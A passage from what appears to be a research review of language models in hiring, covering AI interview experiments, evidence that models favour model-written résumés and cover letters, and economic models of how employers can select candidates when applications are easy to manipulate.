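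About 5% of applicants refused to talk to the agent, and it had technical problems in another 7% of interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the results come from one provider, one labor market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company after the study ended.

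### How accurately models judge candidates

A stricter test is whether a model's own judgment of candidates predicts their later careers. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 recorded interviews with applicants for technology jobs in the United States, then looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job, was employed or held a senior position.

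The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected how they scored the rest of the interview. They also gave candidates similar scores, which made strong and weak candidates harder to tell apart. The AI did not show these problems, which supports the claim that a machine reader is more consistent.

But people can succeed in the wider labor market without being good at the advertised job. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, so some people it scored highly may have found work because other employers were using it too.

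Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied a system that interviews candidates and grades their skills. The system belongs to micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Some recruiters saw the AI's report along with the résumé, while others saw only the résumé and an automated score based on it. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had picked them. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5 points, so its true size is quite uncertain.

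In a second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior programming job, and the platform asked a random group of them to complete the AI interview. Finalists from that group had a pass rate in the human interview 20 percentage points higher than other finalists, but with only 70 finalists in total, the simplest comparison can't rule out chance. The report seems to help most where résumés are least informative. In past data from the platform, rankings based on the usual information about junior candidates placed someone who passed the final interview above someone who failed 62% of the time, and adding the report raised this to 79%. For more senior candidates, the rise was from 78% to 86%.

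Aka and colleagues did not observe later performance or retention, so their results don't show whether candidates who passed the interview went on to do the job well. They cite older research by Hoffman and others in which managers who overrode a job-test score hired people who left sooner. That research supports automated scoring with evidence from after hiring, but the score came from a test, not from a language model reading an application. Among these field studies, only Jabarian and Henkel's measures performance on the job, and in that study people made the hiring decisions.

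A model has the capacity to consider every candidate, but candidates have to take part, and many in these experiments did not. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, 75% of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it, and recruiters in practice ignored them. Avery and colleagues found that asking for a recorded interview roughly halved the share of applicants who continued. Even among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, only 44% continued, compared with 92% when the employer asked for no interview.

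### What a candidate's own model can supply

A machine reader helps only if it measures something that the candidate's own model can't provide. A written application does little to ensure this. If every applicant can have a model answer the employer's questions, asking everyone the same questions may produce similar answers, however carefully the employer's model reads them.

An interview can do better because the candidate has to respond on the spot. About 21% of the people who completed the AI interview in Aka and colleagues' second experiment had listed at least one required skill on their résumé that they couldn't demonstrate at all. A model that only polished the résumé could not have revealed this. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown a skill.

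The advantage lasts only while candidates answer the questions themselves. Micro1's pass mark included an automated proctoring score, and Jabarian and Henkel mention applicants reading from a script as a risk that voice agents have to handle. Asking everyone the same questions makes comparison fairer but also makes answers easier to prepare. Follow-up questions that depend on the last answer make scripts less useful, though a candidate with a fast enough model on a second screen could get help with those too.

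## The view that models favor model-written text

An employer's model can read every application in the same way and still be unfair if it consistently scores model-written text higher. Models may prefer model-written text in general, which would put people who write for themselves at a disadvantage. Or each model may prefer its own text, so that the result depends on whether the applicant and the employer use the same one. So far, the evidence for a general preference is much stronger than the evidence for self-preference.

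### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the model descriptions, and the same five made the choices. For products, the writer model worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the seller's own description. For papers it had the full text without the abstract, and for films only the title and year. The prompts for choosing resembled requests people might make of an assistant, such as asking which of two papers to include in a literature review.

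A model might choose model-written text because the text is better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked research assistants to make the same choices without knowing who had written what. They measured bias as how much more often the models chose model-written text than the assistants did.

| Writer model | Item described | People chose the model's text | Models chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
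| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, where people mostly preferred the seller's description. It is much smaller for papers and films, and there is no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are also uncertain, because only 13 assistants took part, six for each kind of item. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

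Weak human writing probably doesn't explain the result. The same team, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), points out in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals to describe their products and that researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They were answering Yu (2025), who had noted in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told the models which text came from a person. The models may therefore have responded to features of the prose without recognizing that an AI had written it. An applicant who writes her own letter loses out either way, but telling a model to ignore authorship should help only if the model is responding to authorship.

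Many models also tend to pick whichever text comes first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which stops this habit from creating a false preference, but the habit can still make a real preference look weaker. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, it will choose model-written text only 58% of the time overall.

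Because the same five models did both the writing and the choosing, their choices can also be tested for self-preference. If all the models like GPT-4's writing, and GPT-4 tends to choose model-written text whichever model wrote it, then GPT-4 will often choose its own descriptions even without a self-preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, removed both effects from the 21,828 valid choices that Laurito and colleagues had recorded and found a self-preference of 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A self-preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in these data, but one of 2 or 3 points can't be ruled out. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the sellers' between 77% and 95% of the time.

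Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. But the analysis uses only the original team's public data, so others can check it. The result applies to five models from 2024 or earlier, and to descriptions of goods, not people.

### Résumé summaries from before language models

The most direct test in hiring comes from Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They started with 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had posted on a résumé-building site before language models were common. Each résumé opened with a summary of the person's background, typically about 50 words long. Xu and colleagues removed the summary and had a model write a new summary of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. They did this with nine models, then showed each model its own summary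 next to the human one, in random order, and asked which candidate was stronger. The models saw only the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé or a job description.

Xu and colleagues measured bias in two ways. The first, statistical parity, is the difference between how often a model chose its own text and how often it chose the other. If *p* is the share of pairs in which it chose its own, the bias is

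p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A model with no preference would choose its own text half the time and score zero. GPT-4o scored 97.6 points, which means it chose its own summary in almost 99% of pairs.

This measure takes no account of quality, so a model that simply wrote better summaries would also score highly. The second measure, equal opportunity, tries to hold quality constant. For their main estimates, Xu and colleagues used a regression that allows for differences between the two summaries in length, vocabulary, tone and grammar, and in how closely each matches the rest of the résumé:

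log(p / (1 − p)) = β + the effect of measured differences in quality

If the two summaries are equally good by these measures, the choice depends only on β. For GPT-4o, β is about 2.3, or odds of 10 to 1 in favor of its own text. It would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, and the difference is the reported bias of 82 points. By the same calculation, the larger models would choose their own text 83% to 91% of the time. The often-quoted range of 67% to 82% for these models is the difference between the two shares, though it is easy to misread as the share for their own text.

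| Reader model | Bias before adjusting for quality | Bias after adjusting | Own text chosen, after adjusting | Adjusted bias when the model only revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 82 | 91% | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 79 | 89% | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96 | 78 | 89% | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 72 | 86% | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94 | 68 | 84% | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93 | 67 | 83% | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 28 | 64% | 26 |

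The other two models were much smaller versions of Llama, and after the adjustment they showed little preference or none.

A regression can adjust only for measured qualities, so Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to judge some of the pairs. Three people judged each type of comparison, with 30 pairs each. This version of the measure is the percentage of pairs on which the model agreed with people when they preferred its summary, minus the percentage on which it agreed when they preferred the other one. A model that always agreed with people would score 0 (100 − 100), and one that always chose its own text would score 100 (100 − 0). GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when people thought the human one was better.

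The main experiment gave the models an important advantage, because they could draw on the whole résumé when writing a summary and the reader saw only the summary. In one of the paper's examples, a job seeker had written that she wanted a customer service job where she could use her outgoing attitude. GPT-4-turbo's version mentioned a degree, a second language and high customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from further down the résumé. Anyone who saw only the two summaries would learn more about her from GPT-4-turbo's. A real employer would usually have the rest of the résumé too, so a model's summary would add less.

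Xu and colleagues ran a second test that largely avoids this problem. They asked each model to improve the wording of the person's own summary without adding or removing facts, which is closer to how a cautious applicant would use a model. The bias fell (for GPT-4o, from 82 to 49 points), but the six larger models would still choose their own revision between 73% and 84% of the time, as the last column of the table shows. At least for models of that generation, a light edit was enough to gain most of the advantage. Researchers still disagree about how much of this preference is bias rather than a reasonable response to clearer prose. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of peer-review data gives some reason to doubt that it is mostly bias.

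### One model's text against another's

These comparisons with human text cannot show whether it matters that the applicant and the employer use the same model, because any other model's summary might have done as well. To test this, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B choose between their own summaries and each other's.

Before any adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summary in 64% of pairs, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's in 70%, so the 64% alone doesn't establish self-preference. Llama was close to indifferent between its own text and either rival's. After the adjustment for quality, only DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own text over both of the others', and it would have chosen its own just 56% to 58% of the time.

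DeepSeek-V3 also did best in the test with revised summaries, but here GPT-4o, not Llama, did worst. GPT-4o chose the other two models' revisions over its own about three times out of four, and both of those models also chose their own revisions over GPT-4o's more often than not.

When people's judgments replaced the regression, none of the three models showed a statistically significant self-preference against another model. This is weak evidence either way because there were so few pairs. For Llama against GPT-4o, the interval runs from −22 to 47 points. In Xu and colleagues' results, only DeepSeek-V3 consistently prefers its own résumés to those of other models, although their abstract states that models in general do. On the whole, the results fit Żatuchin's conclusion that models largely agree about which writing they prefer.

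### From paired choices to a shortlist

To estimate what the bias would do in practice, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting. In each round, a reader model received ten summaries and picked four. People had written five of the summaries, and the reader model had written the other five for the same candidates. An unbiased model would pick two from each group on average. They ran the simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations with each of three reader models.

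The paper reports that candidates who used the reader's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in automobiles and agriculture. These figures are also differences between two percentages, not ratios. If the percentages are shares of the shortlist, a difference of 60 points means that model-written summaries took 3.2 of the four places (80%) and human-written ones took 0.8. A candidate with a model-written summary would be four times as likely to get a place, a much bigger advantage than "60% more likely" suggests. At the low end, the split would be about 2.5 places to 1.5.

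The simulation probably overstates what an applicant could gain today. The readers again saw only summaries, and half of every pool was entirely human-written, which is increasingly unrealistic. No pool contained text by a third model, so the advantage may come from using any good model rather than the employer's in particular.

Xu and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was an instruction telling the reader not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The second was a vote among three models, the original reader and the two small Llama models.

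| Reader model | Adjusted bias | With the instruction | With a vote of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction is easy to add and helped a great deal with Llama. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would each still choose their own text about 80% of the time. This fits Yu's suggestion that the models respond mainly to the text's style, which an instruction about authorship doesn't change.

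Voting worked better, but perhaps because the added votes were close to random. If the two extra voters tossed coins, they would disagree half the time and leave the decision to the original reader. The other half of the time they would agree at random and decide the outcome. That would halve the bias, from 82 points to 41 in GPT-4o's case. The smallest Llama model may not be much better than a coin, since the features in the regression explained almost none of its choices. Random votes also make a panel worse at recognizing strong candidates, so an employer who wanted to use this remedy would need to check that the panel still picks good people.

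### When every applicant uses a model

As more applicants use models, the comparison with human text matters less, and whether some models serve their users better than others matters more. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, using newer models and no human-written letters. They matched each of ten real job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, with 50 real CVs, half of them a good fit for the job and half a moderate fit. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter of roughly 350 to 400 words for every candidate, 5,500 letters in total.

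Nine of the writers were commercial services, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and these nine also acted as readers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop. Each reader scored candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. Pagan and colleagues repeated everything four times, producing 414,000 evaluations.

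When the readers saw only letters, they largely agreed on which models wrote the best ones. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above a reader's average, and those by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 above. Llama-3.1-8B came last, at 0.53 below. An applicant who switched from Llama to Gemini would therefore gain about 1 point, which is about half the gap of roughly 1.9 points between the letters of well-matched and moderately matched candidates.

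Once the readers could also see the CV, most of this advantage disappeared. The best writers were only 0.12 points above average, and GPT-4o-mini fell slightly below it. Readers also agreed much less about how the writers ranked, though the two small models stayed at the bottom. Self-preference was visible but small. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which favored itself most, scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, compared with 0.10 above average for the nine readers as a group. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favor its own letters.

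Pagan and colleagues then counted how many candidates would lose a place in the top 25 for each job. They took the 25 candidates that a reader had ranked highest on their CVs alone, gave them all letters by one model, and gave the other 25 candidates letters by another. Even when the same model wrote every letter, about two of the top 25 dropped out once the letters were added. In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates had letters by Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones had letters by DeepSeek V3.2, a further 1.8 dropped out. With the most sensitive reader, the extra loss reached 3.2.

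That is serious for those candidates, who would never learn the reason. But it would happen only if every strong candidate used the weakest tool and every weaker candidate used one of the best, so the typical effect must be smaller. Pagan and colleagues argue that poorer applicants would suffer most, because they may have to use a model that runs on their own computer. Many of them could use the free version of a commercial chatbot instead, so the disadvantage may depend more on knowing which tools are good than on money. The two laptop models are also much smaller than most of the others, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of where a model runs.

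### What the readers reward

To explain the ranking, Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of each letter, such as its length, readability and emotional tone, and estimated how much each one affected the score when readers saw only the letter. Similarity to the job advertisement had by far the largest effect. A letter one standard deviation more similar than average scored about 0.83 points higher. Readability came second, at 0.30 points. All nine readers gave higher scores for both, and lower scores to letters with more paragraphs or an angrier tone.

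These preferences explain much of how the writers scored. GPT-4o-mini's letters were 0.59 standard deviations closer to the advertisement than average, which alone would add about half a point (0.59 × 0.83 = 0.49), roughly the advantage they had. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the hardest letters to read, and DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote the shortest, which also lowered its scores because readers rewarded length. When the CV was visible, similarity to the CV counted as much as similarity to the advertisement, so echoing the advertisement no longer set GPT-4o-mini apart.

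Pagan and colleagues also checked whether readers responded to anything about a writer beyond the measured features, such as a hidden signature in its prose. When readers saw both documents, the job, the candidate's CV score and the reader's general strictness explained 90.6% of the variation in scores. Adding the writer's identity raised this to 91.1%, and adding the measured features instead raised it to 91.0%. The features therefore account for nearly all of the writer's effect, which was small once the reader had a CV.

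Similarity to the advertisement is close to what Cui and colleagues measured as tailoring on Freelancer.com. The readers may thus be rewarding the same quality that human employers used to reward, which doesn't sound like a bias, but a model can supply that quality for any candidate. In Pagan and colleagues' data, letters for the well-matched candidates were about as similar to the CV as to the advertisement, while letters for the other candidates were more similar to the advertisement. The writer models seem to have made up for a weaker CV by repeating more of what the employer had asked for.

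### If applicants try to guess the employer's model

Suppose two equally good applicants compete for one place, and the employer has GPT-4o choose between their summaries. If both write their own, each has a 50% chance. If only one uses GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues' adjusted estimate puts her chance at 91% and her rival's at 9%. If both use it, each has a 50% chance again. Using the model adds 41 points to an applicant's chances whatever the other one does, so both will use it, and neither ends up better off. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good writer model a "gate tax," which people have to pay just to avoid being passed over.

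If self-preference were strong, an applicant choosing a model would want to know which one the employer uses. Suppose 60% of employers read with model A and 40% with model B, and each model chooses its own text over the other's 64% of the time, as DeepSeek-V3 did against GPT-4o. An applicant who knew the employer's model could match it and would, 64% of the time, beat a rival who had used the other model. An applicant who didn't know would do best to use A, and would beat a rival who used B 53% of the time (0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.36). That edge is small, but it would always favor the most common model, so applicants would gradually adopt that model's style. Xu and colleagues warn that this style could become locked in over repeated rounds of hiring. Knowing which model an employer uses would become valuable, and employers would have a reason to keep it secret or to switch models from time to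 time.

The evidence suggests that models mostly agree about which writing is best. In both of Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3's summaries beat GPT-4o's, no matter which of the two models read them. If models do agree, applicants don't need to guess which model an employer uses. They could all use the model that writes best, and their writing would probably converge on one style faster than if each employer's model had its own preference.

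It might be hard to tell which model writes best, though. GPT-4o chose its own summaries over Llama's in 72% of pairs when both wrote from scratch, but in only about 25% when both revised a person's draft. GPT-4o-mini was one of the two best letter writers only when the readers had not seen the CV. Rankings also change with every new release, so advice about which model to use would soon be out of date.

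Convergence would make applications harder to tell apart. A model's letters for different candidates for the same job were already much more alike than its letters for different jobs. Adding a model-written letter to a CV also made well-matched candidates slightly harder to distinguish from moderately matched ones. The gap between the two groups' scores was 2.25 points when readers saw only CVs, 2.12 when they saw both, and 1.89 when they saw only letters. Pagan and colleagues had sorted the candidates by their CVs, which favors the CV in this comparison.

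## The view that better selection rules can limit the damage

Several theorists argue that the harm language models do in hiring depends largely on what employers ask applicants for and how much weight they give it. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) supports the fear that AI makes strong and weak candidates look alike, "but only if the evaluation mechanism remains static." An employer who sets routine tasks will get much the same work from everyone, but may still be able to tell candidates apart using tasks that depend on their own ideas. Models keep improving at those tasks too, so the employer would have to keep finding new ones.

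Qian and Yu ask more generally how much information any selection rule can extract from applicants' writing when some applicants are better at manipulation than others.

### Why written reports lose their value

In Qian and Yu's model, an employer hires a fixed share of applicants. It can see each applicant's observable quality, which summarizes credentials and work history, but not their hidden quality, which also affects how well they would do the job. Applicants make a claim about their hidden quality in a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. An honest report costs nothing, while an exaggerated one costs

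c((r − x) / θ)

Here *r* is the quality an applicant claims, *x* is the applicant's true, hidden quality and *θ* is manipulation ability. The cost *c* rises more and more steeply as exaggeration grows. An applicant with twice the manipulation ability can exaggerate twice as much for the same cost. The employer announces its rule first, and applicants then choose their reports.

Suppose a job is worth 1 to every applicant and *c* squares the number in brackets. If the employer requires a report of at least *r*, applicants will exaggerate as long as this costs them no more than 1, which means as long as r − x is no greater than θ. The employer therefore hires everyone for whom

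x + θ ≥ r

It wanted to select on hidden quality, but it has selected on hidden quality plus manipulation ability. If the two are unrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and *s*, the correlation between their sum and hidden quality is

1 / √(1 + s²)

The table also shows the average hidden quality of the people hired when the employer takes the top fifth of applicants, assuming both traits follow a bell curve. An employer who could see hidden quality directly would get an average of 1.40.

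| Spread of manipulation ability (*s*) | Correlation with hidden quality | Average hidden quality of those hired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Reports lose their value when some applicants become much better at exaggerating than others. The average ability to exaggerate makes no difference. If a new model let everyone exaggerate by the same extra amount, the employer could raise its cutoff by that amount and hire the same people.

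Qian and Yu prove that no selection rule can get around this, even one that gives stronger reports a higher chance of success instead of setting a single bar. Suppose two applicants have the same credentials, but the first is ahead by 1 in hidden quality and the second is ahead by 10 in manipulation ability. In the squared-cost example, no rule can make the first more than 1 percentage point more likely than the second to get the job, because (1/10)² = 0.01. As manipulation ability varies more across applicants, most pairs differ far more in that ability than in hidden quality, and the best rule comes ever closer to hiring on credentials alone. Qian and Yu call this result "strategic feature collapse."

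The model fits cover letters imperfectly because it allows reports to improve without limit. Once every applicant can produce an excellent letter, the employer can't raise the standard any further, even if everyone is equally good at using language models.

It is also unclear whether differences in manipulation ability are still growing. Letters' scores on Freelancer.com varied more after models arrived, as you would expect when only some workers use them. But Pagan and colleagues found only small differences between commercial models' letters once the reader could see a CV. As nearly everyone starts using a good model, the differences may shrink again, and the limit on how good a letter can be may matter more.

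### Credentials first, with a second route

Hiring on credentials alone misses people whose hidden quality would make up for a weak record. Qian and Yu propose two tracks. Applicants with strong credentials get the job without submitting a report. Some with weaker credentials can still qualify by meeting a demanding report requirement, which the employer adjusts to their credentials. To make room for them, the employer slightly raises the credentials required to be hired without a report.

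The second track can find good people even when most reports contain little information about quality. Suppose hidden quality runs from 0 to 1 and nobody in a group has a manipulation ability above 10. If the bar is 10.8, an applicant whose quality is below 0.8 can't profitably reach it. An applicant with a quality of 1 can, but only with a manipulation ability of at least 9.8. Everyone who passes therefore has a quality of at least 0.8, but very few people pass.

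Qian and Yu prove that when manipulation ability is widely spread, a more complicated rule adds hardly anything to the gain from the second track. But that gain is also very small. In one of their examples, hiring on credentials alone yields a value of 1.375, and the second track adds about 0.01 divided by the spread of manipulation ability. At a spread of 10, the addition is less than a tenth of 1% of that value. The employer also has to know the highest manipulation ability in each group, which it could hardly do in practice, especially as every new model would change it.

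An optional route may also attract weaker applicants. *When “Signals” Boomerang* describes a freelance platform that let workers offer employers a guarantee. Employers were less likely to hire workers who offered one, and those workers did perform worse on average.

### Why employers may still ask for useless reports

Qian and Yu judge a rule by the value of the people hired minus the resources applicants use to exaggerate. A private employer has no direct reason to care about those resources. In one of their examples, the employer hires the same people it would have chosen on credentials, but first makes them submit a report. It sets the standard for the report just low enough that all of them find it worth meeting. The employer does equally well with or without the reports, but producing them can take resources worth almost as much to applicants as the job itself.

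Employers may prefer to ask for letters just in case they are useful. *The Test-Optional Puzzle* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) shows that, under a broad set of assumptions, a college never does worse by requiring test scores, since it can decide afterwards how to use them. An employer could reason the same way about letters. The time needed to read them normally discourages employers from asking for too many, but using a model to read them saves much of that time. The waste is likely to be greatest with take-home assignments, because an employer can always ask for a longer one.

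Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, reach a similar conclusion about allocating resources by traits that people can fake. Even a rule that accounts for faking usually leads people to fake if it is designed only for accuracy, and faking burdens them heavily. Perez-Richet and Skreta therefore look for the best rules under which people gain nothing by faking. In earlier work that Qian and Yu summarize, the two economists found that approving some people who fall short can help, because those people then have less reason to fake.

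### Promising to give letters less weight

An employer can also keep asking for letters but give them less weight, which makes exaggeration less worthwhile. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe what the selector sees as

x = η + mβγ

Here *η* is what the person would have produced with no incentive to impress, which is what the selector wants to know. *γ* is the person's gaming ability, *β* is the weight the selector gives *x*, and *m* is how easy *x* is to manipulate. More weight leads to more gaming, which makes *x* less informative.

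If *m* is 1, and *η* and *γ* are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1, the selector's average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| Weight on the letter (*β*) | How the employer arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes letters at face value | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Adjusts the weight until it matches the evidence | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.29 |
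| 0 | Ignores letters | 1.00 |

An employer that takes letters at face value does no better than one that ignores them. If it keeps adjusting the weight it gives letters to match what it learns from its hires, it settles at 0.68. Lowering the weight to 0.59 would work better still, because applicants would then exaggerate less. If applicants' ability to game letters were three times as spread out, the best weight would fall to 0.33.

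The promise is hard to keep. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight to put on their letters is 0.74, so the employer is tempted to rely on the letters more than it said it would. Applicants who expect this will exaggerate more from the start.

Applicants learn to write for the whole market, so if one small employer gives letters less weight, they will write much as before and the employer will only make less use of the evidence it has. Frankel and Kartik expect competing banks or colleges to end up at the equivalent of 0.68, and suggest that government intervention or collusion could reduce the weight on letters. The remedy therefore suits a selector large enough to influence how people write, such as a national admissions body, better than a firm with one vacancy. Qian and Yu's employer also has to commit to its rule in advance, but the limiting case, hiring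 on credentials alone, is an easier promise to keep because an employer that never collects letters can't be tempted to use them.

In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik add that showing the same material to more people can make it less informative for those who could already see it. People have more reason to polish a public profile that hundreds of employers read than a letter to one employer.

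### Adding a cheap test

*Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the cost of evaluating candidates properly. According to Qian and Yu, the paper shows that when uninformative applications deprive inexperienced people of a chance, a relatively cheap assessment between the application and the full evaluation can restore it.

For example, suppose an interview costs an employer $300 and reliably identifies good matches, each worth $2,000. If 10% of inexperienced applicants are good matches, interviewing one brings in $200 on average, so the employer interviews none of them. Now suppose a $20 test passes 90% of the good matches and 30% of the others. A quarter of those who pass are good matches, so interviewing one of them brings in $500 on average, more than the interview costs. After paying for the tests, the employer gains about $52 per inexperienced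 applicant, and nine out of ten good matches now get an interview.

An AI interview could serve as such a test, but it may save the employer money while burdening applicants. Many applicants dropped out of the experiment by Aka and colleagues, who also cite evidence from technology jobs that requiring an AI-scored interview put off women and the best-qualified applicants most. If good candidates are the most likely to leave, the calculation above is too optimistic. Employers also need to be sure that applicants take the test without help, which is easier under supervision.

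To limit the damage, a test also has to affect who gets hired. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) model young researchers who either study their field deeply or use AI to produce many papers without understanding the field. Recruiters see how many papers each researcher has and the result of an interview that catches some of those who lack understanding. If recruiters value papers enough to hire on them alone, the interview has no effect and nobody in the model studies deeply.

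If recruiters hire only people who have many papers and pass the interview, the most able researchers will study deeply as long as the interview screens out enough of the people who lack understanding. Suppose an able researcher values a job at 10 and counts the extra effort of deep study, compared with the shortcut, as a loss of 4. The interview must then screen out at least 40% of people who lack understanding. Even an accurate interview may not be enough. If nobody studies deeply, recruiters will assume that anyone who passes was lucky and hire no one, which leaves researchers with no reason to start studying deeply.

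### Giving every candidate the same polish

Manipulation ability depends partly on having a good model. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, consider two groups of equally qualified candidates, one of which has a better model. The models improve a résumé's style without changing its facts. The employer's software scores each résumé, and the employer sets the passing score high enough to keep out unqualified people.

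Under Cohen and colleagues' two-ticket scheme, the employer runs every résumé through its own model and counts whichever version scores higher. Applicants who wrote unaided get most of the benefit, since a second rewrite hardly changes a résumé that a good model has already improved. Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme never widens the gap between the groups or lowers the share of qualified people accepted, as long as the employer doesn't have to raise the score needed for acceptance. The employer won't have to raise it if its model is no better than the best one candidates use.

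They tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers. The employer and a random half of the candidates used GPT-4o, and the other half had a weaker model or none.

| Job | Model available to the other half | Qualified candidates accepted: one ticket, then two | Size of the gap between the halves: one ticket, then two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11%, 14% | 10 points, 5 points |
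| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9%, 11% | 9 points, 8 points |
| Project manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12%, 13% | 4 points, 3 points |
| Designer | None | 22%, 38% | 27 points, 1 point |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26%, 30% | 15 points, 8 points |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33%, 36% | 0 points, 1 point |

The scheme helped most when the other half had no model. It made little difference to the gap when that half had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, so it may help less now that good free models are common. The test was also easier than real hiring because a résumé counted as qualified if its owner's occupation matched the job. The software had to distinguish designers from project managers, but not good designers from bad ones.

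If the employer's model favors model-written text, having a model rewrite every résumé should reduce the disadvantage of people who write their own. But by design, applicants can no longer stand out through good prose, so the method suits résumés, where employers mainly want facts, better than letters.

### Letting candidates choose who interviews them

When employers let candidates choose between a human and an AI interviewer as a courtesy, the choice can also affect who gets hired. Jabarian and Reshidi (2025) studied this choice using the customer service experiment that Jabarian ran with Henkel.

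Suppose half the candidates are strong, and that 66% of the strong and 90% of the weak pick the AI. Together these rates give the overall share of 78% in that experiment. Then 42% of those who pick the AI are strong, compared with 77% of those who pick a human, so an employer can learn something about a candidate's strength from this choice before the interview begins.

Jabarian and Reshidi fitted a model to the experiment to work out who gains, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes the results. If the employer ignores which interviewer a candidate chose, candidates pick the one that makes them look better, and the employer hires more people, including more poor matches. If the employer uses the choice without candidates' knowledge, it hires more accurately and weaker candidates lose. Once candidates understand this, weaker ones have a reason to avoid the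 AI, so the employer should learn less from the choice. The employer and strong candidates still gain slightly, and weaker candidates still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. In the simulations, using both kinds of interviewer worked best overall.

The selection procedure also matters when models act for both sides. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares a single judgment by one model with an exchange between a candidate's AI agent and an employer's. The exchange mainly changed which candidates passed, rather than how many. The simulation had no real candidates or data on later job performance, so it can't show which procedure chose better.

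### Whether credentials favor people who already have advantages

Relying on credentials rewards people who have had the chance to earn them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, calls the four-year degree a "blunt, expensive proxy for competence" that shuts out capable people. Even a standardized test can favor richer students, because students who take a second test get another chance at a good score. Shah finds that among American students who take the ACT in school, disadvantaged students are 30% less likely to also take the SAT than peers who attend the same schools and have similar earlier results.

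Qian and Yu's measure of welfare ignores who gets the jobs, and their second track only partly answers the objection. To pass that track, an applicant needs both high hidden quality and nearly the highest manipulation ability in the group. A talented person with weak credentials and no good language model would fail both tracks. Ashlagi and colleagues' proposed test would serve that person better, if models can't help much with it.

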